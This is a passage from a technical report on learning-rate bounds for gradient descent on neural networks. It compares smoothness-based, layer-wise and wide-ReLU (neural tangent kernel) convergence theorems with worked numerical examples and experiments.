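Nguegnang and colleagues set D = 1 and kept the original penalties. Their starting weights have a squared norm of 15 at depth three and 16 at depth four, so the first step is 1 in the three-layer network and about 0.01 in the four-layer one. Training converged, and faster than with the fixed ceiling. For the three-layer network, the same theorem permits a first step of only 3 × 10⁻⁵ under the fixed ceiling, which is so small mostly because it allows for weights that training may never reach. The rule with the larger first step gives a weaker guarantee on the weights, whose norm provably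 stays below about 7,900 instead of 18.

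## Step-size bounds from the smoothness of the loss

The second rule of Nguegnang and colleagues shortens the step when the weights are large. The same caution applies to losses without a penalty, because their curvature grows with the weights. Neural network losses have no smoothness constant L, since their curvature has no upper limit and, with ReLU, their gradient also jumps. If such a loss had a known L, the descent inequality would give both a step size and a convergence rate. For example, with L = 20 and a starting loss 1 above the minimum, full-batch gradient descent at η = 1/L = 0.05 would bring the smallest squared gradient norm down to 0.01 within 4,000 steps.

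### Curvature without an upper limit

The smallest example is a linear network with two weights and one training example, whose input and target are both 1:

F(w₁, w₂) = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)².

The loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² has second derivatives w₂² with respect to w₁ and w₁² with respect to w₂, and its mixed second derivative is 2w₁w₂ − 1. The loss is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1, and there the matrix of second derivatives has eigenvalues 0 and w₁² + w₂². The sharpness, which is the larger eigenvalue, is therefore 2 at (1, 1), about 100 at (10, 0.1) and about 10,000 at (100, 0.01), although all three settings compute the same function. The stability threshold for the step size falls from 1 at the first setting to about 0.02 at the second and 0.0002 at the third.

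So no single η works from every starting point. If both weights start at the same value w, they stay equal, and each step multiplies them by 1 − η(w² − 1). When w² > 1 + 2/η, this factor exceeds 1 in absolute value, and the weights grow in magnitude by a larger factor at every step. At η = 0.1, a start at 4 leads to −2, then −1.4, and on towards the minimum at −1, whereas a start at 5 leads to −7, 26.6 and −1,853. Any usable condition on η must therefore depend on the starting weights or on the weights reached so far.

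### Gradients that jump

With ReLU, a smoothness constant can fail to exist even in a tiny region. Take one hidden unit with weight w and an outgoing weight fixed at 1, and two training examples with inputs 1 and −1 and targets of −1. The summed loss is

½(max(w, 0) + 1)² + ½(max(−w, 0) + 1)² = ½(|w| + 1)² + ½.

The slope is close to −1 just left of zero and close to 1 just right of it. The gradients at −s and s differ by more than 2, while the weights differ by 2s, so L would have to exceed 1/s for every positive s, however small.

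Without a finite smoothness constant, the descent guarantee no longer holds. For any η below 1, gradient descent on this loss ends up alternating between η/(2 − η) and −η/(2 − η), except from rare starting points that lead exactly to zero. At η = 0.1 the loss settles 0.054 above its minimum, and halving η roughly halves this excess. Higher accuracy therefore requires a smaller constant step size even without gradient noise, which happens here because the kink is at the minimum.

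Smooth activations avoid the kink in ReLU. GELU, which is common in language models, is z times the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, and its second derivative never exceeds 0.8. The function GELU(βz)/β approaches ReLU as β grows, but its largest second derivative is about 0.8β, so a step-size bound that relies on this derivative shrinks to zero.

### Smoothness on a bounded region

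With a smooth activation, a finite L exists on every bounded region of weights. On the disc w₁² + w₂² ≤ R², for instance, the largest curvature of the two-weight loss is 1 + 3R²/2, reached on the edge where w₁ = −w₂. This bound helps only if training stays inside the disc, and whether it does depends on the step size being chosen.

Bounding the distance the weights travel resolves this circularity. With η ≤ 1/L, each step lowers the loss by at least η‖∇F‖²/2, so the sum of η‖∇F‖² over all steps is at most 2F(θ₀). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weights move by at most √(2T F(θ₀)) in K steps, where T = Kη is the training time. One can therefore fix T, set R = ‖θ₀‖ + √(2T F(θ₀)), compute L on the disc of radius R and train with η = 1/L, and the weights will stay in the disc until time T.

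From (2, 2), where the loss is 4.5, training for one unit of time gives R = 5.8, L = 52 and η = 0.019. For 100 units, R is 33 and η drops to 0.0006, so training takes about 160,000 steps. The smallest squared gradient by time T is at most 2F(θ₀)/T. Because L grows in proportion to T, the number of steps K grows like T², so this bound falls like 1/√K, compared with 1/K for a loss with a global L.

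### Smoothness that grows with the gradient

Another fix is to let the bound on the curvature grow with the gradient. A loss is (L₀, L₁)-smooth if every eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives has absolute value at most L₀ + L₁‖∇F(θ)‖. *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) traces this condition to a 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, who proposed it to explain why gradient clipping works well. Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a set limit to that limit before the update.

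The condition leads to an explicit step size. Moving a distance s can multiply L₀ + L₁‖∇F‖ by at most e^(L₁s), because the gradient changes no faster than the curvature allows. Now choose

η = 1/(L₀ + L₁‖∇F(θ)‖).

The weights then move by less than 1/L₁, so the curvature along the way is less than e times the starting bound. The second-order expansion of the loss then shows that the loss falls by at least (3 − e)η‖∇F‖², or about 0.28η‖∇F‖². This rule behaves like ordinary gradient descent with η = 1/L₀ when the gradient is short, but as the gradient gets long, the weights move by almost 1/L₁ regardless of its length, as with clipping.

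The adaptive rule can take far fewer steps than a constant step size. The loss w⁴ has no global L, but it is (L₀, L₁)-smooth with L₀ = 16 and L₁ = 1. Starting from w = 100, gradient descent with a constant η diverges unless η is below 5 × 10⁻⁵. With η = 4 × 10⁻⁵, it takes about 310,000 steps to reach w = 0.1, compared with about 300 for the adaptive rule.

Network losses need not satisfy the condition. The gradient is zero at every minimum of the two-weight loss, so L₀ alone would have to bound the curvature, w₁² + w₂², which grows without limit along the minima. Conditions that bound the curvature by the value of the loss fail for the same reason, since the loss is also zero there. Mu and Klabjan note that researchers usually check such conditions by experiment, and that proofs cover only special cases, such as two-layer networks with one layer frozen and deep linear networks whose layers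 stay balanced in size. On the balanced line w₁ = w₂, the two-weight loss satisfies the condition with L₀ = 3.2 and L₁ = 1.

### A formula in the size of the weights

Mu and Klabjan instead bound the curvature by a polynomial in the size of the weights, which covers the unbalanced minima too. Their theorem concerns full-batch gradient descent on feedforward networks without biases, with D layers of any width, any data and any starting point. The activation must have a bounded slope that changes at a bounded rate, which admits tanh and GELU but excludes ReLU. The step size is

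η = 1 / (C (1 + √F(θ)) (1 + ‖θ‖ + ‖θ‖² + … + ‖θ‖^(2D−2))),

where F is the mean loss and

C = 2^(2D+3) D⁵ c_J c_x² c^(3D) M.

Here M is the size of the largest layer, counting the input as a layer, and c_x is the largest absolute value of any input coordinate. The constant c_J bounds the second derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction, and c bounds the activation's growth, slope and curvature. The formula uses 1 in place of any of c_x, c_J or c that is less than 1. For GELU, c is about 1.13. Everything in the formula is known before the step, so this is a quantitative guarantee. The loss falls at every step, and the smallest squared gradient after K steps is of order K^(−1/D).

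Even a simple network can attain the degree 2D − 2. In a chain of D linear layers with one weight each, the second derivative of ½(w₁w₂⋯w_D − 1)² with respect to w₁ is the squared product of the other D − 1 weights. This degree and the earlier bound on distance together give the slow rate. By time T the weights may have grown like √T, so the permitted step may have shrunk like T^(1−D), and reaching time T then takes about T^D steps. At depth four, halving the bound on the squared gradient takes 16 times as many steps. If the weights stay bounded, a constant step suffices and the rate improves to 1/K.

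The table compares the conditions so far on the two-weight loss, started at (2, 2).

| Condition | Largest first step η |
|---|---|
| Convergence in practice | 0.67 |
| 2 divided by the sharpness at the start | 0.18 |
| (L₀, L₁)-smoothness on the line w₁ = w₂ | 0.086 |
| 1/L on the disc for one unit of time | 0.019 |
| 1/L on the disc for 100 units of time | 0.0006 |
| Mu and Klabjan's formula | 0.0000066 |

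The first row has isolated exceptions. At η = 1/3, for example, the first step sets both weights to exactly zero, where the gradient is also zero.

The formula gives far smaller step sizes on realistic networks. One example is a GELU network with 3,072 inputs scaled between −1 and 1, hidden layers of width 512 and one output, trained with binary cross-entropy. The weights in each layer are initialized with variance one over the layer's number of inputs, and the starting loss is 0.69, the value for a network that gives both classes equal probability. The formula then limits the first step size to about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ with two layers and 5 × 10⁻²¹ with four.

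Mu and Klabjan trained GELU networks of the same width on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, at constant rates of 0.05 to 0.1. These rates also apply to a mean loss, so they need no conversion. At depth four, the gap is about 19 orders of magnitude. The comparison is not exact, because the experiments used ten outputs and batches of 512.

Mu and Klabjan trained with a modified version of C that keeps the formula's dependence on the weights and the loss but replaces the constants with α‖θ₀‖^(2D−2), where α = 0.75. On CIFAR-10, the resulting step size starts near 0.3 and decreases as the weights grow. Training was faster and more stable than with the constant rates, which supports that dependence but not the magnitude of the derived formula. Part of the advantage may come from larger early steps, since the largest constant rate was only a third of the rule's initial step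 size.

Mu and Klabjan also tested whether depth itself slows training, using networks whose layers share one weight matrix, so adding layers adds no parameters. Deeper networks trained more slowly, except that the two-layer network improved quickly and then stalled at a higher loss than the others. They leave open whether any proof could remove the dependence on depth.

Under the same formula, a smooth activation that closely approximates ReLU permits only a much smaller step. For GELU(100z)/100, c is about 80, compared with 1.13 for standard GELU, which makes the permitted step for a two-layer network about 10¹¹ times smaller. Mu and Klabjan acknowledge that their approach leaves gradient descent on ReLU networks largely unexplained.

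### Transformers and other architectures

Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, uses polynomial smoothness for a wider family, which includes residual networks (whose blocks add their output to their input) and transformers, the architecture behind most language models. The theorem allows a constant step size in the interval

0 < η ≤ min{(2 − δ)/L, 1},

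apart from at most finitely many exceptional values. The number δ, between 0 and 2, is a safety margin. L bounds the smoothness on a ball around some stationary point θ*, a point where the gradient is zero, and the radius R of the ball satisfies

R² = ‖θ₀ − θ*‖² + max{(4ρ + 2)/δ, 0} · F(θ₀).

The number ρ limits how strongly gradient steps can push the weights away from θ*. Wherever the gradient in the ball is longer than a tolerance ε, the theorem requires

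∇F(θ)·(θ − θ*) ≥ −ρ‖∇F(θ)‖².

One step then increases the squared distance to θ* by at most η(2ρ + η)‖∇F‖². The sum of η‖∇F‖² over all steps is at most 2F(θ₀)/δ, so the weights never leave the ball, however long training lasts. This improves on the earlier disc, which had to grow with T.

The choice ρ = R/ε always satisfies the requirement, but it makes the ball very large. Substituting it into the formula for R gives R ≥ 4F(θ₀)/(δε), so R must be at least 400 when F(θ₀) = 1, δ = 1 and ε = 0.01. If the loss were convex around θ*, ρ could be 0 and the ball could be much smaller.

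The theorem makes several other assumptions:

- Training is full-batch, with the squared loss averaged over examples.
- Every block is real-analytic, meaning that a power series represents it near every point. GELU, tanh, softmax and the usual normalisation layers qualify, but ReLU does not.
- With N examples and outputs of dimension d, some block has more than Nd trainable parameters, and its derivatives satisfy a rank condition. In Wang's worked example, one GELU layer near the output has more than Nd hidden units.

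With 50,000 examples and ten outputs, that layer would need more than 500,000 units, although the other layers may be narrow. Wang notes that the requirement may not be sharp.

Under these assumptions, and after an arbitrarily small rescaling of the blocks, gradient descent from almost every initialization reaches a point where the gradient norm is at most ε. The theorem does not guarantee that the loss is low there. Wang bounds the loss at each step by a product of factors below one, but the factors can approach one during training, so the product need not tend to zero.

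Nobody can evaluate the interval before training, because L is a polynomial in ‖θ*‖, R and the largest gradient in the ball, and the theorem does not give the polynomial's coefficients or degree. Mu and Klabjan also object that the position of a stationary point and the largest gradient over a ball are hard to compute.

Wang's corollary on learning rates estimates how the upper limit scales under Xavier initialisation, which gives each weight a variance of 2/(d_in + d_out), where d_in and d_out are the dimensions of its matrix. For D layers, the limit is at least of order

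1/(1 + √(rD))^q.

Here r is the bottleneck dimension, found by taking the smaller dimension of each weight matrix and then the largest of these values. The width of a hidden layer does not appear in the bound because the expected squared size of a Xavier matrix is 2d_in d_out/(d_in + d_out), which is at most twice the smaller dimension. A 768 by 3,072 matrix has an expected squared size of 1,229, and making its longer side a thousand times longer raises this only to 1,536. The limit on η therefore need not fall as hidden layers widen.

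Besides Xavier initialisation, the corollary assumes that the loss stays below a fixed constant for all weights of size up to order √(rD), and that the gradient there grows at most polynomially in √(rD). The first assumption is strong, since even the two-weight loss can reach about R⁴/8 for weights of size R.

Wang gives no value for the exponent q, and the numerical result depends almost entirely on it. For a transformer with 12 blocks and internal vectors of length 768, as in the smallest GPT-2 model, 1 + √(rD) is 97 if D counts the blocks. The expression is then 0.01 for q = 1, 10⁻⁴ for q = 2 and 10⁻⁸ for q = 4, before multiplication by another unspecified constant. Wang takes q to be independent of depth, which treats the smoothness polynomial as fixed, but its degree is 2D − 2 in Mu and Klabjan's calculation for feedforward networks. For 12 layers, that gives q = 22, and the expression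 is 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The corollary is therefore informative about width but gives no learning rate.

### Smoothness measured layer by layer

All these bounds use one smoothness estimate for the whole network, so the most sharply curved layer limits the step for every other layer. On the earlier quadratic with curvatures of 20 and 1, separate steps of 0.05 and 1 would take both weights to the minimum in one update. Shulgin (2026), in *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning*, therefore gives each layer i its own pair of constants, L⁰ᵢ and L¹ᵢ, and lets the layer's smoothness bound grow with that layer's gradient.

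This thesis studies Muon and Scion, two optimisers that work on whole weight matrices. Muon replaces a layer's gradient matrix by an approximately orthogonal one, in which all singular values are close to 1, so the learning rate sets how far the layer moves and the length of the gradient hardly matters. Under the layer-wise model, a move of length t lowers the loss by about

t‖∇ᵢF‖ − ½(L⁰ᵢ + L¹ᵢ‖∇ᵢF‖)t²,

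if one measures the gradient and the move in a suitable pair of norms and ignores the other layers. The best length is ‖∇ᵢF‖/(L⁰ᵢ + L¹ᵢ‖∇ᵢF‖). Where L⁰ᵢ is negligible, this is simply 1/L¹ᵢ, so a layer with ten times the L¹ᵢ of another should have a tenth of its learning rate.

The convergence guarantees assume the smoothness inequality, which Shulgin tested by measuring smoothness along training runs of NanoGPT, a compact implementation of a GPT-2-style language model. Smoothness differed substantially between layers and between groups of matrices, and the fitted two-constant model matched the measurements better than a single constant did. The better fit is weak evidence on its own, because a second free constant can't worsen the fit. The variation between layers is stronger evidence for separate learning rates.

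Measurements along a run cannot establish that the inequality holds elsewhere. The two-weight loss would also look smooth along any run that converges, although no constants satisfy the inequality for all values of its weights. Moving all layers at once adds a complication because the layers interact. At (1, 1), the two-weight loss has curvature 1 along each weight separately, but its sharpness over both weights is 2. Near a minimum of a network with D layers, steps that are safe for each layer separately may have to be up to D times smaller when all layers move together.

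Shulgin's analysis of Muon's approximate orthogonalisation implies that the step should be smaller when the orthogonalisation is less precise. Experiments with NanoGPT confirmed that the two settings need tuning together.

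## Explicit step-size bounds for wide ReLU networks

Mu and Klabjan's formula excludes ReLU, but Du and colleagues obtain an explicit step size for very wide ReLU networks. They avoid needing a smoothness constant by tracking the network's N predictions instead of its weights.

### A recursion for the predictions

Take the two-layer network from the first section, with only the incoming weights trained, full-batch gradient descent, the summed loss and inputs of length 1. Write u for the vector of the N predictions and e = u − y for the vector of residuals. Suppose that no unit switches on or off during a step. Unit r then changes prediction i by aᵣ/√m times the product of its weight change with xᵢ, provided that the unit is active on example i. Inserting the earlier update formula, with aᵣ² = 1, and adding up the units gives

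e(k+1) = (I − ηH(k)) e(k),

where Hᵢⱼ(k) is xᵢ·xⱼ times the share of hidden units that are active on both example i and example j.

If H(k) never changed, this would be gradient descent on a quadratic, with the eigenvalues of H as the curvatures. Between the ReLU's kinks, each prediction is a linear function of the incoming weights, so the sharpness of the summed loss exactly equals the largest eigenvalue of H(k).

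In an infinitely wide network, the share of units active on both examples becomes a probability. Wu, Du and Ward (2019), in *Global Convergence of Adaptive Gradient Methods for An Over-parameterized Neural Network*, give the resulting matrix in closed form:

H∞ᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ (π − φᵢⱼ)/(2π),

where φᵢⱼ is the angle between the two inputs. H∞ is called a Gram matrix because its entries are inner products, in this case between the gradients of two predictions. It depends only on the inputs.

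Every diagonal entry of H∞ is ½. For two inputs 60° apart, the off-diagonal entry is 1/6, and the eigenvalues are 2/3 and 1/3. For two inputs 1° apart, the smaller eigenvalue is about 0.003, because the network can hardly change one prediction without changing the other. The smallest eigenvalue, which Du and colleagues write as λ₀, sets the speed of the slowest part of training. They prove that it is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel.

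### Why the network has to be wide

The recursion is useful only if H(k) stays close to H∞, which depends on how many units switch between active and inactive. Unit r can switch for example i only if |wᵣ·xᵢ| was initially smaller than the distance R that the unit's weights travel. Initially wᵣ·xᵢ is a standard Gaussian, so this has probability at most about 0.8R. Du and colleagues show that the smallest eigenvalue of H(k) stays above λ₀/2 if R is at most of order pλ₀/N², where p is the accepted probability of failure.

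The distance travelled depends in turn on how fast the loss falls. As long as the residuals shrink at the expected rate, no unit moves further than

4√N ‖e(0)‖ / (√m λ₀).

Each unit in a wider network needs to move less, because more units contribute to the change in the output. Keeping this distance below R requires a width of order N⁶/(λ₀⁴p³). An induction over the steps completes the proof, using the same feedback between fast convergence and small movement as Polaczyk and Cyranka's argument for the flow. For N = 200, λ₀ = 0.2 and p = 0.1, the required width is 4 × 10¹⁹ hidden units, ignoring the unknown constant factor.

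### Where λ₀/N² enters

After one step, the squared length of the residual vector is

‖e‖² − 2η e·He + ‖u(k+1) − u(k)‖²,

plus small terms for the units that switch. The middle term lowers the total by at least ηλ₀‖e‖². The last term measures how far the step can overshoot, and Du and colleagues bound it by η²N²‖e‖². If the network is wide enough for the switching terms to use up no more than a quarter of the gain, the loss shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ₀/2 or better as long as η²N² ≤ ηλ₀/4, which means

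η ≤ λ₀/(4N²).

Their theorem gives this condition as η = O(λ₀/N²), with no value for the constant.

The estimate is crude in two ways. The factor N² covers the case in which every residual changes every prediction as much as possible. The actual change in the predictions is −ηHe, and the largest eigenvalue of H∞, ‖H∞‖, is at most N/2 because the eigenvalues sum to N/2. The second weakness lowers the step-size bound more. The argument weighs the gain in the flattest direction against the overshoot in the steepest one, although these are different directions. For the earlier quadratic with curvatures of 20 and 1, it would require η < 2 · 1/20² = 0.005, one twentieth of the true threshold of 0.1.

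### A step size of 1/‖H∞‖

Wu and colleagues remove both weaknesses by keeping the gain and the overshoot in the same expression:

‖e(k+1)‖² ≈ ‖e‖² − 2η e·(I − ½ηH)He.

Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the gain is 2ηλ and the overshoot is η²λ². The gain exceeds the overshoot when η < 2/λ, so the error shrinks in every direction if η < 2/‖H∞‖. The theorem sets η to order 1/‖H∞‖ and requires width of the same order as before. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of steps falls from (N²/λ₀²) log(1/ε) to (‖H∞‖/λ₀) log(1/ε).

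Since ‖H∞‖ is at most N/2, the value 1/‖H∞‖ is never below 2/N for the summed loss. For the mean loss this is a step size of 2, whatever the number of examples. (For inputs of length √d, with initial weights scaled down to match, one has to divide by d.)

The data determine how much larger the bound is than 2/N. Wu and colleagues trained networks of width 5,000 on 1,000 random inputs in 200 dimensions, once with independent Gaussian coordinates and once with strongly correlated ones, and tracked the extreme eigenvalues of H(k) for 100 steps. The table uses a constant of 1 in both bounds.

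| Inputs | Least eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | λ₀/N² | 1/‖H∞‖ | η in their runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.19 | 2.8 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.36 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Correlated | 0.033 | 291 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0034 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The sharper bound is about two million times the older one for the independent inputs and 100,000 times for the correlated ones. It is 70 to 700 times the step size that Wu and colleagues chose, so these runs provide little evidence about whether training would still work at the bound.

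The figure of 2.8 is easy to reproduce. For small ρ = xᵢ·xⱼ, the entries of H∞ are close to ρ/4 + ρ²/(2π). With random directions the first term dominates the largest eigenvalue, and a standard result on random matrices gives

‖H∞‖ ≈ ¼(1 + √(N/d))² + ¼,

which is 2.87 for N = 1,000 and d = 200. Real inputs are usually less favourable. Images with only positive pixel values all point in roughly similar directions, and if a typical pair is 60° apart, ‖H∞‖ is about N/6. The bound is then 6/N, close to the worst case.

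Computing the eigenvalues of H∞ is expensive for a large data set, and Wu and colleagues therefore also propose a method, AdaLoss, that finds a suitable step by itself. It uses the step size η/q, where q starts at some positive q₀ and grows according to

q² ← q² + α²√N ‖e‖.

They prove that a sufficiently wide network reaches any target loss for every positive choice of η, q₀ and α. If the first step is too large, the loss may rise at first, but only by a bounded amount, and the large residuals quickly increase q until the step is below the threshold. With ‖e‖² in place of ‖e‖, as in AdaGrad, their proof requires a width that grows as the target loss shrinks. *AdaLoss* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2021) restates the bound of order 1/‖H∞‖ and also studies the method on linear regression, where the number of steps needed to correct an initial step that is too large does not depend on the target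 accuracy.

### Is 1/N² the best known bound?

In 2022, Polaczyk and Cyranka wrote that they knew of no quantitative result for ReLU networks better than order 1/N². But Wu and colleagues had made a better bound public three years earlier. For full-batch gradient descent on the incoming weights, it is larger by a factor of at least order N. With N = 50,000 and the summed loss, their bound is at least 4 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the 1/N² bound.

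Polaczyk and Cyranka were discussing SGD, however, and neither Du and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues cover random batches. *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) does cover them, but its step size contains an unspecified polynomial in N, so it cannot contradict the remark. In *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks*, Razborov (2022) trains both layers of a ReLU network at different rates and improves on earlier convergence results, but for gradient descent rather than SGD. The remark may well have been a fair description of published bounds for SGD.

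It does not describe a real limit on SGD. A short calculation, separate from these published theorems, shows that wide networks tolerate much larger steps. Start with the linear model that an infinitely wide network follows, and let θ* be the closest weights to the start that fit every example. Suppose that one SGD step adds up the gradients over a batch B of b examples. The squared distance ‖θ − θ*‖² then changes by exactly

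−2η‖e_B‖² + η² e_B·H_B e_B,

where e_B contains the residuals on the batch and H_B is the corresponding b by b block of H∞. The diagonal entries of H_B are ½, so its largest eigenvalue is at most b/2, and the change is at most −η(2 − ηb/2)‖e_B‖². Every batch with a nonzero residual therefore brings the weights closer to θ* if η < 4/b. In the usual convention, which averages over the batch, the condition is a step size below 4. The number of examples does not appear in it.

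At η = 2/b, or 2 in the usual convention, each step multiplies the squared distance on average by at most 1 − 2λ₀/N. The share of units that switch within a fixed number of steps shrinks like 1/√m as the width m grows. A wide enough network therefore follows the linear model until the loss falls below ε, with any desired confidence. This result gives a number for the step size but none for the width, the reverse of Polaczyk and Cyranka's theorem.

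A proof that tracks the loss instead of the distance to θ* gives a much smaller limit on η. With batches of one example, the expected overshoot in ‖e‖² can be as large as η²‖e‖²/4, while the guaranteed decrease is only 2ηλ₀‖e‖²/N. The decrease is guaranteed to offset the overshoot only for η up to 8λ₀/N, which is 0.0015 for N = 1,000 and λ₀ = 0.19, whereas tracking the distance gives a limit of 4. A step size between these limits can raise the loss on average, but the weights still get closer to a perfect fit.

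### Deeper networks and other losses

Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove convergence for ReLU networks with L hidden layers, keeping the first and last weight matrices fixed. They need a replacement for the descent inequality, which fails at the kinks. Near a random start, with high probability, their networks satisfy

F(θ + v) ≤ F(θ) + v·∇F(θ) + A√F(θ) ‖v‖ + B‖v‖²,

where ‖v‖ is the largest singular value among the changes to the weight matrices. They call this property semi-smoothness. The term with A pays for the units that switch during the step. It is proportional to √F, so it fades as the loss falls, and in a wide network it matters less than the last term. For a network with one output, B is of order NL²m.

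They also show that the gradient cannot vanish while the loss is high. If s is the smallest distance between two inputs, ‖∇F‖² lies between order (sm/N²)F and order (LNm)F. The lower bound is again a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, and together with semi-smoothness it gives linear convergence with a constant step size.

These bounds are loose. Their ratio, LN³/s, is 10¹⁰ for N = 1,000, L = 1 and s = 0.1, ignoring the unknown constants. The corresponding ratio in the two-layer networks of Wu and colleagues, that of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of H(k), was about 15 for independent inputs and 8,800 for correlated ones. Allen-Zhu and colleagues did not try to optimise their polynomials, which they acknowledge may be too large to apply in practice. They attribute most of the excess to a worst-case treatment of the ReLU kinks.

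Their step size also contains a factor of 1/m, but only because Allen-Zhu and colleagues do not divide their network's output by √m. The factor disappears under the scaling of Du and colleagues, which the table uses throughout, with the summed loss, one output and inputs of length 1. The table omits constant factors.

| Theorem | Algorithm | Weights trained | Width | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
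| Du and colleagues | Full-batch | Incoming | N⁶/(λ₀⁴p³) | λ₀/N² |
| Wu and colleagues | Full-batch | Incoming | N⁶/(λ₀⁴p³) | 1/‖H∞‖, at least 2/N |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Full-batch | L hidden layers | Polynomial in N, L and 1/s | s/poly(N, L) |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | SGD | L hidden layers | Polynomial in N, L and 1/s | bs/(poly(N, L) log² m) |
| Polaczyk and Cyranka | SGD | Both layers | N^1.25 | Some positive number |

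For the mean loss, the first step size becomes λ₀/N and the second becomes at least 2. Du and colleagues also analyze training both layers, but only for gradient flow, so that result gives no step size.

Most later work in this line has concentrated on the width. According to Polaczyk and Cyranka, Allen-Zhu and colleagues require a width of order N²⁴L¹², which Zou and Gu reduced to N⁸L¹² a year later, also for SGD on deep ReLU networks. For one hidden layer, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi need N⁴/d³ units to train the incoming weights with SGD. With N = 50,000, d = 3,072 and L = 1, these three widths are about 6 × 10¹¹², 4 × 10³⁷ and 200 million, again ignoring constants. Only the last is small enough for a computer to store. Nguyen's N² bound, which Polaczyk and Cyranka improved on, is for training both layers with gradient descent.

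Ji and Telgarsky showed in 2020 that for classification with the logistic loss, a two-layer ReLU network can be wide enough even if its width grows only like a power of a logarithm. A step size that does not depend on N is natural here too. The second derivative of the logistic loss with respect to the prediction is at most ¼, so in the linear model the sharpness of the mean loss is at most ‖H∞‖/(4N), which is at most 1/8. The threshold 2/sharpness is therefore at least 16, compared with 4 for the squared loss.

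### A bound for a single ReLU unit

One explicit theorem for SGD on a ReLU needs no width at all, because the network is a single unit, max(w·x, 0), with d weights. The inputs have independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and another unit with fixed weights w* produces the correct answers. If w starts close enough to w*, SGD with batches of b examples converges at a linear rate with

η = 3 / (4(9d/b + 25/16)).

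This is about 0.07 when b = d. For d = 784 and a batch of 128 it is 0.013, and it approaches 0.48 as the batch grows. The formula depends on the ratio d/b but not on N. Gaussian inputs have length about √d, so the gradient from a single example is long and mostly points away from w*. Averaging over a batch cancels much of this noise.

The constants are again cautious. Close to w*, and with fresh examples in every batch, the error w − w* follows the same recursion as in linear regression on the half of the inputs that activate the unit. Minimising the expected squared error after one step gives

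η = ½ / ((d + 2)/(2b) + (1 − 1/b)/4),

or about 0.67 when b = d and both are large. The theorem's step is roughly a tenth of this, give or take a factor of two for the scaling of the squared loss.

The result depends on both assumptions. The Gaussian distribution guarantees that the inputs cover all directions evenly and that about half of them activate the unit. The starting condition excludes a unit that is nearly opposite to w*, which would be active on the wrong examples. Someone training a network does not know w* and so cannot check the starting condition.

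### An experiment with 200 examples

Polaczyk and Cyranka ran an experiment small enough to compare directly with the bounds. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on N = 200 random inputs from the unit sphere, with full batches and a momentum of 0.9, and varied the input dimension and the width. They used η = 0.15 when training only the incoming weights and η = 0.002 when training both layers. The comparison that follows was calculated for this report.

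For these inputs, the earlier approximation gives the values below. If the outgoing weights start with variance 1/m, as in Polaczyk and Cyranka's theorem, H∞ applies without conversion. The last column uses the limit for gradient descent with momentum, which is (2 + 2β) divided by the sharpness.

| Input dimension, d | ‖H∞‖ | 1/‖H∞‖ | Largest stable η with momentum 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
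| 50 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 3 |

The other bound, 1/N², is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. How far the experiment's step size is from this bound depends on how the code scaled the loss, which Polaczyk and Cyranka do not specify. Their theory uses half the summed squared error. The standard squared loss in PyTorch, a software library, averages over the examples and omits the factor ½, so a step size of η on that loss is equivalent to 2η/N on the theoretical one.

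| Weights trained | η as reported | Equivalent if the code summed the loss | Equivalent if the code used PyTorch's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| Both layers | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |

If the code summed the loss, the step size of 0.15 is 6,000 times 1/N² but within a factor of six of 1/‖H∞‖ for all three dimensions. If the code averaged the loss, the ratio to 1/N² falls to 60, and 1/‖H∞‖ is about 90 to 500 times larger than the experiment's step. Momentum makes the effective rate ten times higher in both cases. On either reading, then, the sharper bound for training the incoming weights is at most barely smaller than practice requires.

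On the averaged reading, 0.002 would be slightly below 1/N² for both layers. The gap that Polaczyk and Cyranka describe would then be absent from their own experiment, apart from the factor of ten for momentum.

The two reported rates differ so much because training the outgoing weights adds a second matrix to H, whose entries are products of hidden-unit outputs, summed over the units. ReLU outputs are never negative, so all these entries are positive, even for orthogonal inputs, and together they produce a large eigenvalue. If the incoming weights start with variance 1/d, the largest eigenvalue of the new matrix is about Nm/(2πd), or 32m/d for N = 200. With m = 1,000 and d = 50, this is 640, compared with 2.5 for H∞. The largest stable η with momentum drops from 1.5 to 0.006.

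With a summed loss, a step size of 0.002 would be stable up to about m/d = 60, so it looks like a sensible single choice for a range of widths. With an averaged loss, it would be stable up to a ratio of nearly 6,000 and needlessly slow for most networks. This weakly suggests that the code summed the loss. The evidence is weak because people often pick learning rates simply because they work.

### Lazy training

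All the wide-network bounds in this section rely on lazy training, in which the weights stay so close to their starting values that the network behaves like a linear model. The theorem of Du and colleagues requires an extreme form of this. With N = 200, λ₀ = 0.2 and p = 0.1, each unit's weight vector starts with length about √d and may move by at most a small constant times 5 × 10⁻⁷. The network can still fit the data because so many units each contribute a little.

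Wider networks change less during training, as the theory predicts. Du and colleagues trained networks of several widths on 1,000 random inputs in 1,000 dimensions. In wider networks the loss fell faster, fewer units switched on or off, and the largest distance moved by any unit was smaller. However, networks may approach linear behaviour slowly as width grows. Allen-Zhu and colleagues bound the difference between the trained network's output and its linear approximation, but the bound shrinks only like m^(−1/6), up to logarithms, where m is the number of units per layer. Halving the bound therefore takes about 64 times as many units per layer.

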